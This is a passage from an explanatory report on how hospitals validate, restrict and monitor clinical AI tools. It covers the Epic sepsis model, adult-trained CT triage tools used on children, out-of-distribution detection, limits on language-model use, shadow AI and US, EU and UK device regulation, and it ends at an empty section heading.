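Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In a University of Michigan news release, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A later study elsewhere, which also used diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same version. The patients also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

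Epic also objected to the threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. That is true, but at a higher threshold the model would have caught even fewer than 33% of the sepsis cases.

Another weakness of the first version was that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order is of little use. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when another group counted only predictions made before treatment began. Results were also poor in two county emergency departments in Texas, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024)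 found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%.

### What the second version shows

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted the model before introducing it. For each system, the researchers found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

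| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the first version, whose AUROC in the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the thresholds still varied widely from site to site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

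The differences would also have been hard to predict. If MetroHealth had applied Michigan's sensitivity and specificity to its own lower rate of sepsis, it would have expected about 6% of its alerts to be correct, but 20% were. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that starts outside the hospital, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth. Most MetroHealth patients also stayed only a few hours, so the model had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

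These sensitivities exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't make reliable predictions in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the hospital counted them as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch about 42% of all cases.

Measured performance still depends on the definition of sepsis, too. At Mass General Brigham, the same patients and scores gave an AUROC of 0.94 with the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 with the one Epic used to train the model, and 0.85 with one that the national public health agency designed for surveillance.

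The way researchers count predictions also affects a model's measured performance. Tuttle and colleagues first used the highest score from each hospitalisation, taken from the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each correct one. They then checked every hour whether a patient's recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one.

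The Tufts hospitals used the model without local adjustment, which may explain part of this poor result. At Mass General Brigham, where staff had trained the model on local data, the AUROC for individual predictions over the next eight hours was 0.84. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, so a hospital that follows this advice should test the model with muting switched on.

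### Software for scans of children

Hospitals often can't find out whether a product suits a particular group of patients. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a 2025 study by Kelly and colleagues, *Safe for kids?*, which found that suitability for children was unclear for 41% of radiology AI devices, though some of those devices may work well in children.

In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned about a triage tool that had failed to detect bleeding inside a child's skull. The Royal College advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the supplier of which patients and uses the product was trained and tested for. If a tool has not been tested in children, the Royal College recommends that hospitals either avoid using it for them or subject it to rigorous local oversight and audit.

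### Testing whether results carry over

A hospital can start by comparing its own patients with those in the published study. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference a validation gap and suggest comparing the settings, the mix of patients and the eligibility rules. With enough data, a hospital can also train a simple model to predict whether a patient came from the study or from the hospital. If its predictions are no better than chance, the two groups are similar in the characteristics it was given. If they are accurate, the characteristics the model relies on show how the groups differ. Training the model requires individual records from the study, which a manufacturer may not share.

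If results for separate groups are available, a hospital can weight them by each group's share of its own patients. Suppose half of its patients are over 69, 40% are 34 to 69 and the rest are younger. At Tufts, about a quarter were over 69. Based on the results by age above, the hospital would expect a sensitivity of about 65% instead of 62%, and a specificity of about 81% instead of 88%. Alerts would rise from about 140 to 215 per 1,000 hospitalisations. This estimate assumes that patients of the same age are alike in both places, so it is more useful as a warning that performance may differ than as a substitute for testing the model at the hospital.

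The simplest test checks only whether the software has been installed correctly. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, found that different versions of a common programming library processed images differently and changed the models' results. They now send each hospital ten benchmark examinations with the model, and the hospital checks that its predictions match the developers'. This can reveal a faulty installation in an afternoon, but it can't show that the model is accurate for local patients.

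To measure a model's accuracy on its own patients, the hospital needs local validation, which compares the model's outputs with a reference standard. The number of patients with the condition matters more than the total number of patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, usually the patients with the condition. If one patient in fifty has it, 100 cases require about 5,000 patients. If a tool detects 90 of those 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. If it detects 18 of 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to distinguish a very good tool from a mediocre one.

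Past records are the quickest source of data, but shadow mode is a better test of how the tool will work day to day. It shows whether results arrive in time and what happens to incomplete inputs, which researchers usually remove from datasets. When Kadoury and colleagues ran three heart models automatically on angiograms (X-ray videos of the heart's arteries) in Montreal, 92 of 607 jobs failed because the files contained no images of the required type. Warnings in shadow mode also can't prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event and makes a correct warning look wrong.

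Shadow mode can't, however, show how clinicians will use the output. One of the Montreal models, DeepRV, estimates how well the right side of the heart is pumping. Using it raised cardiologists' accuracy from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%, so the students' improvement would overstate what a hospital could expect from its cardiologists. After shadow mode, it therefore makes sense to begin live use with a few clinicians and check how their decisions change.

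The hospital also needs results by subgroup. DeepRV's AUROC was 0.80 in internal testing, but Kadoury and colleagues report 0.55, close to chance, for patients whose heart attack came from a blocked right coronary artery. These patients were among those who most needed the model's result, because that artery usually supplies the right side of the heart.

However, results for small groups are uncertain. The sensitivity of 35% among Tufts patients under 34 was measured in 54 patients with sepsis, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 49%. Even the top of that range is clearly below the 67% in the oldest group. With only 10 young patients with sepsis, the hospitals couldn't have been confident of any difference.

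### What local validation costs a small hospital

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation study before a hospital introduces any prediction model. This is realistic for a large teaching hospital but harder for a small one. Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals include two critical access hospitals, a US category for small rural hospitals. Together, those two had 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months, by the definition used to train the model. If the cases were split about evenly, each hospital would need almost a year to collect 100 cases and nearly two years to collect 200, and Epic might release an update in the meantime.

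Local validation also requires equipment and staff. In the Canadian project, every site needed its own connection to the hospital's image archive and a powerful graphics processor. Someone has to establish the correct answers for the test cases, and a small hospital may have only one radiologist. If every hospital had to fully validate each product and each update, many small ones would probably never use AI, or would use it without validating it.

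But small hospitals also have fewer specialists who might notice an error, so they can't simply trust results from elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is for similar hospitals to test a model together, provided they also report their results separately. If the model performs about equally well in ten rural hospitals, an eleventh can rely on that evidence with some confidence. Sperrin and colleagues make a similar argument about using T-MACS across Britain. The eleventh hospital would still run the benchmark cases and a few weeks of shadow mode, mainly to check that the share of patients flagged looks normal.

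If performance varies as much as it did for the COVID-19 model, the shared result can't replace a local one. In that case, a hospital that can't run its own test should wait, or use the tool only where a clinician would make the same decision without it.

Repeated validation doesn't always require a full study. A hospital could rerun the benchmark cases after every software update, and collect new local cases only after a major change to the model, the equipment or the patients, or when monitoring suggests a decline in performance. For the first two years, its sampled reviews could also count towards the 100 cases if they included enough patients whom the tool did not flag.

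### Patients whom nobody has studied

Strict limits protect patients from a tool that may not work for them, but they also deny it to patients it would help. Children, members of small ethnic groups and people with rare diseases are frequently missing from studies, so a rule that allows use only where direct evidence exists will exclude them most often.

How much excluded patients lose depends on the care they would get without the tool. Suppose an excluded group of 1,000 patients includes 20 with a serious condition, and doctors find 14 of them without help. With the tool, the doctors would find 17 if it works as well as it does for other patients, but only 11 if it works badly and they trust it too much. Since the possible gain and loss are both three patients, the hospital should use the tool only if it is more likely than not to work. In a clinic with no doctor, where nobody would otherwise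 look for the condition, even a mediocre tool might help, as long as patients with a negative result didn't then ignore their symptoms.

Before excluding a group of patients, a hospital also needs a reason, beyond a lack of data, to think the group is different. At Mass General Brigham, the group recorded as multiracial or other had only 36 cases of sepsis. A rule requiring 100 cases in every group would have excluded these patients, although the model's AUROC for them was 0.90, almost the same as overall, and there is no obvious reason it should fail for them. The case for excluding a group is much stronger when its members differ in something the model measures, as children do. A pulse of 130 is normal in a baby and alarming in an adult, and a child's skull and brain look different on a scan.

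A hospital can sometimes change how it uses a tool instead of switching it off. For Tufts patients under 34, the model missed about two thirds of sepsis cases, but 23% of its alerts were correct, a higher share than for older patients. A hospital could reasonably respond to alerts about young patients while telling staff that a low score should not reassure them. It could also try a lower alert threshold for these patients, but it would have to test how many false alarms that caused.

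For many excluded groups, the best option is to keep the tool out of their care while collecting evidence on how well it works for them. A hospital can run a head-scan tool on children's scans in shadow mode, if the software accepts them, and compare the results with the radiologists' reports. One general hospital might see only a few children a year with bleeding inside the skull, so several would have to pool their cases, preferably with a children's hospital. Manufacturers may have little commercial reason to fund such a study, since children account for a small share of scans, but hospitals could ask for one as a condition of buying the adult product.

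## How can a hospital keep an AI system within its approved use?

A hospital has to write down which patients a tool suits, precisely enough for a technician to turn the decision into rules. The manufacturer's statement of intended use is often too vague for this. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) checked the statements for 139 products on sale in Europe for six items: the medical condition, the body part, the patients, the users, the setting and how the product works. Only seven statements contained all six. Only 29 named the patients, including two of the 18 for triage products. Thirteen had disclaimers that contradicted the product's claims. One chest X-ray tool, for example, listed suspected abnormalities, but its statement ruled out use as a diagnostic device. The companies supplied these statements in 2022, and newer ones may be better.

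A hospital therefore needs its own statement of approved use. The example below is for an imaginary general hospital with a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans.

| Item | Approved use |
|---|---|
| Product | Head CT triage tool, version 4.2 only |
| Purpose | To move scans with suspected bleeding inside the skull up the radiologist's list |
| Not approved for | Diagnosis, sending patients home, or treating a scan without a flag as normal |
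| Patients | Aged 18 or over, in the emergency department |
| Scan | Whole head, no contrast dye, slices 2.5–5 mm thick |
| Scanners | The two in the emergency department, with their current software |
| Users | On-call radiologists and emergency radiographers who have completed the training |
| Exclusions | Unknown age, skull surgery in the past 30 days, badly blurred or incomplete images |
| What happens to excluded scans | The list shows "not analysed" and the reason. Children's scans go to the top. For other excluded scans, the radiographer phones the radiologist if anything looks abnormal |
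| Responsible person | The lead emergency radiologist, who reviews the statement every six months |

Real products have limits like these. The FDA record for BriefCase, a tool of this kind, restricts it to patients aged 18 or over and scans without contrast dye. Another tool automatically excludes scans from Siemens machines unless the slices are 2.5 to 5 mm thick, according to Innolitics' *Heuron ICH*, a copy of the tool's FDA record.

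Slice thickness can matter a good deal. Innolitics also reproduces test results for a tool that looks for acute bleeds between the brain and the skull. At one alert threshold, the tool detected 91.4% of them on slices thinner than 1.5 mm and 82.4% on thicker ones. If those rates held elsewhere, a hospital that switched to thicker slices would miss about 90 more of every 1,000 such bleeds.

The limit on what the tool is used for may matter most, and no software can enforce it. Suppose the tool detects 90% of bleeds. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, patients whose bleeds the tool misses wait their normal turn. But if a junior doctor sends patients home because their scans weren't flagged, some of them go home with a bleed.

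### Filters on patients and scans

Every CT scan has a digital header that usually contains the patient's date of birth, the body part, the scanner and the slice thickness. Routing software can read the header and pass on only the scans that match the approved use. This is cheap and works well if the header is right. But some hospitals register unidentified patients with a placeholder date of birth, such as 1 January 1900. An unconscious child registered this way would appear to be 126 years old and pass a rule that only requires patients to be 18 or over. The rule should also reject missing and implausible ages.

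The filter can use a list of permitted scan types or a list of forbidden ones. A permitted list is safer because it keeps out any new type of scan until somebody has considered it. But the tool may silently stop working when a label changes, as happened to one of the Mayo Clinic's algorithms, so someone has to watch how many scans it processes.

An image-quality check examines the image itself for problems the header doesn't show, such as patient movement or a missing top of the head. It can, for example, measure blur and count slices. But confused patients are more likely to move, and confusion can be a symptom of a bleed. The check may exclude some of the patients who most need a quick reading, so a person should look at their scans promptly.

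Other limits depend on facts that only staff know. At Capio S:t Göran, a Swedish hospital, AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025), in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, report that staff worried the remaining radiologist might overlook symptoms that a woman had mentioned to the radiographer. Staff planned to have radiographers mark these cases in the image archive so that the cases would go to a special list. They also didn't know how well the AI worked for women with breast implants, and wanted this tested scientifically.

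A department can test its filters every month with a few dummy scans, such as one of a child, one with contrast dye and one with no date of birth. It should check whether the tool analysed each scan and where the scan ended up.

### Images unlike the training data

A scan can pass all these checks and still look unlike anything in the tool's training data. The patient might have a metal plate in the skull, or the scanner might have new image-processing software. Out-of-distribution detection looks for such unfamiliar scans by comparing each new scan with the training data.

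One common method uses the Mahalanobis distance. The developer first runs the training scans through the network and records the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each scan. These numbers are called features, and there may be hundreds of them. The developer then calculates the average of each feature (together written μ) and a table of how the features vary with one another (the covariance matrix, Σ). For a new scan with features *x*, the distance from the average is

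*d* = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)].

Finally, the developer sets a limit that, for example, 95% of ordinary scans fall below. The software rejects any scan above it.

Suppose there are only two features, which usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.8). A scan with both features two standard deviations above average has a *d* of about 2.1. A second scan, with one feature two standard deviations above average and the other two standard deviations below, has a *d* of about 6.3. If the features are normally distributed, 95% of ordinary scans have a *d* below about 2.45, so with that cutoff the software accepts the first scan and rejects the second. It rejects the second because the combination of values is very unusual, even though neither value is more extreme than those in the first scan.

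*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod et al., 2025) tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 14 medical datasets and found that results from everyday photographs did not carry over to medical images. A hospital should therefore ask the supplier for results on scans like its own, including how many unfamiliar scans the detector missed and how many ordinary ones it rejected.

Both numbers matter because unfamiliar scans are rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 head scans in a month are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 16 of them. With the 95% limit, it also rejects 49 of the 980 ordinary scans, so three quarters of its rejections are unnecessary. A limit that only 1% of ordinary scans exceed would reduce the unnecessary rejections to about 10, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar scans.

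A tool can also handle an unusual scan correctly. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact*, reports a test of BriefCase, a product only for adults, on 1,996 head scans of children aged 6 to 17. The tool detected 94.2% of the bleeds and correctly left 94.7% of the other scans unflagged. Together with the positive predictive value of 62.5%, these figures imply about 170 scans with a bleed, about 10 of which the tool missed, and roughly 100 false alarms. An age filter would have rejected all 1,996 scans, including nearly 1,900 that the tool classified correctly.

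Conversely, the tool may miss a faint bleed on an ordinary adult scan that the detector classes as familiar. In 2024 Anthony and Kamnitsas tested models on skin photographs and breast ultrasound images containing rulers or written marks that were absent from the training images. These marks sometimes made the models more confident. Methods like the Mahalanobis distance were generally better than the model's own confidence at detecting the unfamiliar images, but worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. They recommend using both kinds of method together.

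### How excluding patients can harm them

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a case in which a child's head scan waited for hours. The exclusion worked as intended, and the scan was delayed partly because the radiographer assumed the tool would move it up. The College labels the case hypothetical, although the same appendix calls it an anonymised clinical example.

Even without that false assumption, a tool that prioritises only adults makes children wait longer. Suppose a radiologist reads six scans an hour, and a child's scan joins the list behind six others. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the child waits an hour. If two flagged adult scans arrive every hour and go to the top, the child waits an hour and a half. With four an hour, the wait is three hours. Some flags will be false alarms, so a child with a bleed may wait behind adults without one.

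There is some evidence that hospital staff have made this kind of false assumption. Marla Sammer, a radiologist who chaired the American College of Radiology's working group on AI for children, described anecdotes from places that used triage tools only on adults (*AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, 2022). She says that at least a couple of times, people took a missing flag to mean that the AI had found nothing abnormal, when it had never analysed the child's scan. These accounts are second-hand, and Sammer doesn't say whether any child was harmed.

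The Royal College says its American counterpart's 2022 warning was about a missed bleed in a child, but it isn't clear that this happened to a real patient. The American College of Radiology memo presents the bleed under the heading "Case scenario illustrating the problem", so the example may be invented. The memo is about tools that prioritise scans in workplaces shared by adults and children. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, likewise summarise the warning as being about important findings in children moving down the list and the resulting delays.

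If the danger is that the tool misses bleeds in children, the hospital can stop it from analysing their scans. But that doesn't help if the danger is delay, in which case the hospital needs another way to move children up the list.

The department in the Royal College's case sent every child's head scan to the top of the reading list. This delays adults' scans little if children account for one head scan in 50. If they account for one in three, adults with bleeds could wait much longer, and it would be better to have someone look briefly at each child's scan on arrival. Many hospitals face this choice. Sammer (2022), in *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology*, cites research in which just over a quarter of children's CT scans took place at children's hospitals.

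As a second safeguard, the Royal College suggests that radiographers report critical findings directly to the radiologist or check that the tool has moved the scan up. In *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources*, the American College of Radiology asks hospitals to consider the effect on children before they use a tool only in adults. A hospital can measure that effect by comparing how long children wait for a report before and after the tool goes live.

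The radiologist's list should also show whether the tool analysed each scan. If a blank can mean either "no bleed suspected" or "not analysed", staff will sometimes confuse the two.

### Language models that answer any question

A general-purpose language model is harder to confine to its approved use. Its input is ordinary text, so there is no header to filter, and it will usually give a fluent answer even to a question nobody has tested it on. The hospital has to limit who uses the model and for which tasks. For example, the hospital might let doctors on three wards use it to draft discharge letters and summarise records, but not to choose drugs or doses.

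The most dependable limits are on what the model can access. Jason Elrod is the security chief of MultiCare, an American network of 13 hospitals. In IT Brew's *How to prepare for a healthcare AI audit*, he says he cares less about a product's AI label than about which data and systems it can access and what it can do with them. A letter-writing tool with no connection to the prescribing system can't change a prescription, whatever a doctor types.

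The hospital can also avoid an open chat box. A button that drafts a discharge letter from the record leaves much less room for other questions. MultiCare's note-taking software turns off automatically when an appointment ends or the clinician leaves the patient's chart.

If staff need a chat box, a second model can check whether each question belongs to an approved task. Suppose staff ask 10,000 questions a month, 300 of them outside the approved tasks. A checker that blocks 90% of those and 2% of the permitted questions would stop 270 unapproved questions and let 30 through. It would also block 194 permitted questions, and doctors who are refused too often may turn to a chatbot on their phones.

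Some requests combine approved and unapproved tasks. "Write to the patient's GP and recommend a suitable antibiotic" asks for a letter, which is approved, and a treatment decision, which is not. The hospital should define the approved use so that the clinician decides on the treatment and the model only puts that decision into words.

The hospital can estimate how often staff go beyond the approved tasks by reviewing a random sample of the usage log. If 6 of 200 sampled questions fall outside those tasks, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 6.4%. At 10,000 questions a month, that is about 110 to 640 questions. Searching the log for drug names would find more examples for the same effort, but it wouldn't give a rate. Since the questions may contain patients' details, only a few people should have access to them.

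Finding out why staff ask unapproved questions can also help. If most questions about doses come from one ward at night, the staff there may have no pharmacist to call. The hospital could arrange for one or provide a drug reference, which would probably work better than reminding staff of the rules. If many people need the same unapproved task, the hospital could test the model on it and consider approving it.

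### Unapproved tools on personal devices

The log covers only the tools that the hospital provides. Kevin Dunnahoo, who audits healthcare technology for the consultancy Protiviti, told IT Brew that unapproved use, or "shadow AI", is currently the biggest problem. Some security products can detect traffic from an unapproved chatbot on the hospital's network, but many can't detect what a doctor does over a phone's own connection. Dunnahoo gives the example of AI-enabled camera glasses connected to a phone.

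Surveys suggest that unapproved use is common. In a survey Wolters Kluwer published in January 2026, about 40% of American healthcare workers and administrators said they knew of colleagues who used unapproved AI tools, and nearly one in five said they had used one. Wolters Kluwer sells AI products to hospitals, so it benefits from concern about unapproved ones. But some respondents may not have admitted to breaking their employer's rules, so the true share could be higher.

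Unapproved use also weakens sampled review. If a doctor drafts a note with a chatbot on their phone and copies it into the record, the note looks like the doctor's own work. The hospital can't include it in a sample of AI outputs, and will probably count any error in it as an ordinary human mistake.

A ban is unlikely to stop staff from using unapproved AI tools, because the hospital can't see most of that use. Staff have much less reason to use them if the hospital offers an approved tool that does the same task about as well. More hospitals can now do this. In a 2026 survey of 120 American healthcare leaders, cited by IT Brew, three in four used or planned to use at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier. Once approved tools are in place, anonymous staff surveys can show which needs they still don't meet.

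### Widening the approved use

*AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a 2025 statement from several imaging societies, recommends testing a tool on past cases or in shadow mode, then expanding its use gradually while continuously monitoring it against defined benchmarks. Suppose the imaginary hospital wants to use its head CT tool for children aged 6 to 17. It could first run the tool on past scans, then on new ones in shadow mode. It could then show the flags to radiologists during the day, when a specialist in children's imaging can check each one, and extend this to nights if the results remain good.

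A general hospital could not settle the question from its own scans. If it had 200 suitable scans a year, and bleeds were as common as in the BriefCase study, about 17 would show one. If the AI detected 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 71% to almost 100%. The larger study would therefore have to provide most of the evidence, and the local test would mainly reveal gross failures. The hospital would also need to consider the legal position if the manufacturer's intended use covers only adults.

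The good result in older children doesn't justify using the tool for babies, or using other adult tools for children. Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that applied AI trained on adults to children's images, and all but two reported worse performance. For lung nodules, sensitivity was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. Across all task types, performance was worst in children aged two or younger. It therefore makes sense to lower an age limit in steps, with separate evidence for each step.

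Each step also affects the patients who remain excluded, as Sammer points out in the interview with Hall. If the tool starts to prioritise children aged six and over, a three-year-old may wait behind flagged children as well as flagged adults. The rule that sends children's scans to the top of the queue would have to stay in place for the youngest.

A hospital can also widen the software's use by changing the scan to suit it, but this can put patients at risk. According to the 2025 statement, software for finding lung nodules in adults did better on children's scans when the scans used thinner slices and higher radiation doses. A child shouldn't receive more radiation only to make the software work better.

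A hospital could avoid some of these problems by buying a product meant for children, but few exist. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) counts 42 AI devices labelled for patients under 18, or 4.4% of the total. Sammer told Hall that none of the triage tools are for children.

### When to test again or switch the tool off

A hospital knows about some risky changes in advance, such as a new version of the tool or a new scanner. The Royal College advises particular vigilance after changes like these, including updates to image-processing software. In its breast screening example, such an update tripled the recall rate. It also asks departments to keep an inventory of their AI products and the current version of each. If the routing software compares the installed version with the approved one, it can stop an unannounced update from going straight into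 use.

The staff at Capio S:t Göran suggested testing new versions on VAI-B, a Swedish platform that runs a hospital's images through several commercial AI systems. Gerigoorian and colleagues also describe a plan to track the AI's scores, both overall and for three groups: examinations flagged by the radiologist, those that led to a recall, and those followed by a cancer diagnosis. A change in the last group's scores might reveal a loss of sensitivity that isn't visible in the overall average, though the diagnoses take time to arrive.

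Other changes come to light only after they have affected patients. The table gives rules that the imaginary hospital could adopt for both kinds.

| Event | Immediate response | Before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the tool | Keep the old version, or switch the tool off if that is impossible | Run the benchmark scans and recent local scans through the new version |
| New scanner or image-processing software | Stop analysing scans from that machine | Test the tool on its images and adjust the threshold if necessary |
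| Staff use the tool for a new purpose, such as sending patients home | Stop that use | Tell all users, and validate the new purpose if the hospital wants to allow it |
| An excluded patient's scan gets through | Check recent scans for similar cases | Correct the filter and test it with dummy scans |
| More disagreement with radiologists than the agreed limit | Review extra cases | Find the cause |
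| An unexplained run of missed bleeds | Suspend the tool for the patients affected, or for everyone if the cause could be general | Find the cause, look for other missed cases and repeat the validation |

A single missed bleed shouldn't lead to automatic suspension, because a tool with 90% sensitivity misses about one in ten even when it works as expected. Four misses among ten bleeds would be much stronger evidence of a problem, since the chance of four or more is about 1% if the sensitivity is still 90%. The hospital should still investigate a single miss if the bleed was obvious on the scan or if the miss suggests a fault that could affect other patients.

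Suspending the tool can also cause harm if staff don't know it is off. The tool is then checking no one's scans, but a radiographer who believes it is running may not phone about an abnormal one. The radiologist's list should say that the tool is off, and radiographers should phone about every suspected bleed until it is back on. The on-call radiologist also needs the authority to switch it off at night without waiting for a committee to meet.

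## What do regulators and professional bodies require, and what do hospitals do?

Medical device law in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain puts most of the duty to monitor an AI product on its manufacturer. The rules in all three places do not specify how many outputs a hospital's clinicians should review. Utah's prescribing pilots set such numbers, but only as a condition for waiving state rules.

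| Regime | Who must monitor | Who limits the use | Required sample or frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, products the FDA has cleared | The manufacturer, mainly by handling complaints and reporting incidents. Hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | The manufacturer, through the intended use. Doctors may depart from it | None |
| US, decision support outside device law | Nobody, under device law | The hospital | None |
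| European Union | The manufacturer now, and hospitals too from August 2028 | The manufacturer. Hospitals must follow its instructions from August 2028 | No sample size. Manufacturers write regular safety reports, yearly for the riskiest devices |
| Great Britain | The manufacturer, and in England NHS hospitals under a clinical safety standard | The manufacturer and the hospital | No sample size. Manufacturers write regular safety reports, yearly for the riskiest devices |

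### Devices cleared by the FDA

The FDA clears a product for the intended use its manufacturer states. A company that wants to sell an adult head-scan tool for children generally needs a new clearance. The clearance restricts what the company can claim, but US law leaves doctors free to use a legally marketed device on their patients as they judge appropriate. A hospital that doesn't want an adult tool used on children has to make that rule itself.

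FDA clearance can cover later versions of a product. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, describing future updates and how it will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer doesn't need to submit another application for a change that follows the plan, provided the device stays safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to use these plans for foreseeable updates because doing so can shorten the time to market. A hospital that validated version 4.2 could therefore receive version 4.3 without a new FDA decision.

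The binding US rules on monitoring mostly concern incidents. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules don't require hospitals to look for errors that nobody has noticed.

The adverse event reports that the FDA does receive contain little information about AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the agency's database for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. It found that a lot of data was missing and that entries were often inaccurate or vague. None of the reports covered risks from a model's training and validation data. Another study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 5.2% of AI devices had adverse event reports and 5.8%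 had been recalled, both lower than for other devices that took the same route to market. AI devices may be safer, but staff may also be less likely to report a missed finding than a mechanical failure.

In January 2025, the FDA proposed draft guidance that goes further, covering the management of AI devices over their whole life, including monitoring after release. The draft recommends that companies that rely on monitoring to control a risk describe their plan when they apply, but it doesn't set a sample size, and even a final version would be a recommendation. The agency intended to finish the guidance, according to MedTech Dive, and one FDA agenda lists the final version among its lower-priority documents. It had probably not appeared by October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal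 year.

On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Dolin and colleagues use that guidance to support their case for statistically valid monitoring. The withdrawal doesn't weaken their statistical argument, but a hospital can no longer cite the guidance as the agency's current expectation.

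In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which includes chatbots and note-writing software, and took comments until 19 October. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including clinician review of samples. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is not even draft guidance and creates no current expectations.

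That exchange would rely heavily on the samples. In the earlier example, a hospital that reviewed 100 of 2,000 weekly outputs took about three weeks to detect a fourfold rise in serious errors. A manufacturer that pooled samples from ten hospitals could detect a general decline much sooner, though it might still miss one that affected a single hospital. If the FDA loosens its pre-release tests, it would make sense to require such pooling.

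### Decision support outside device law

Some of the software clinicians use never goes to the FDA, because in 2016 Congress excluded decision support from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline. It must support a health professional, which rules out software that advises patients directly. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

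The pneumothorax tool fails these conditions because it analyses an image. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the laboratory result and guideline behind the suggestion could meet all four.

The FDA explains how it reads the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version said it added conditions that were not in the law. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the new version as more openly permitting software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

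That change may weaken the last condition in practice, because a doctor who sees one drug instead of three can accept it without having to choose. A product can meet the condition by allowing clinicians to check its output, even if they rarely do. In the simulation with drafted messages, physicians could edit every draft but missed most of the errors. Hospitals have a stronger reason to sample the outputs of software outside device law, because the FDA hasn't examined it and clinicians' sign-off may not catch many errors.

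*Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, reports that hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model as decision support without FDA clearance, so only their own governance applied. The FDA's 2022 guidance, however, listed software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device. A hospital shouldn't assume that the FDA has reviewed a product just because it is widely used.

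### Voluntary guidance for American hospitals

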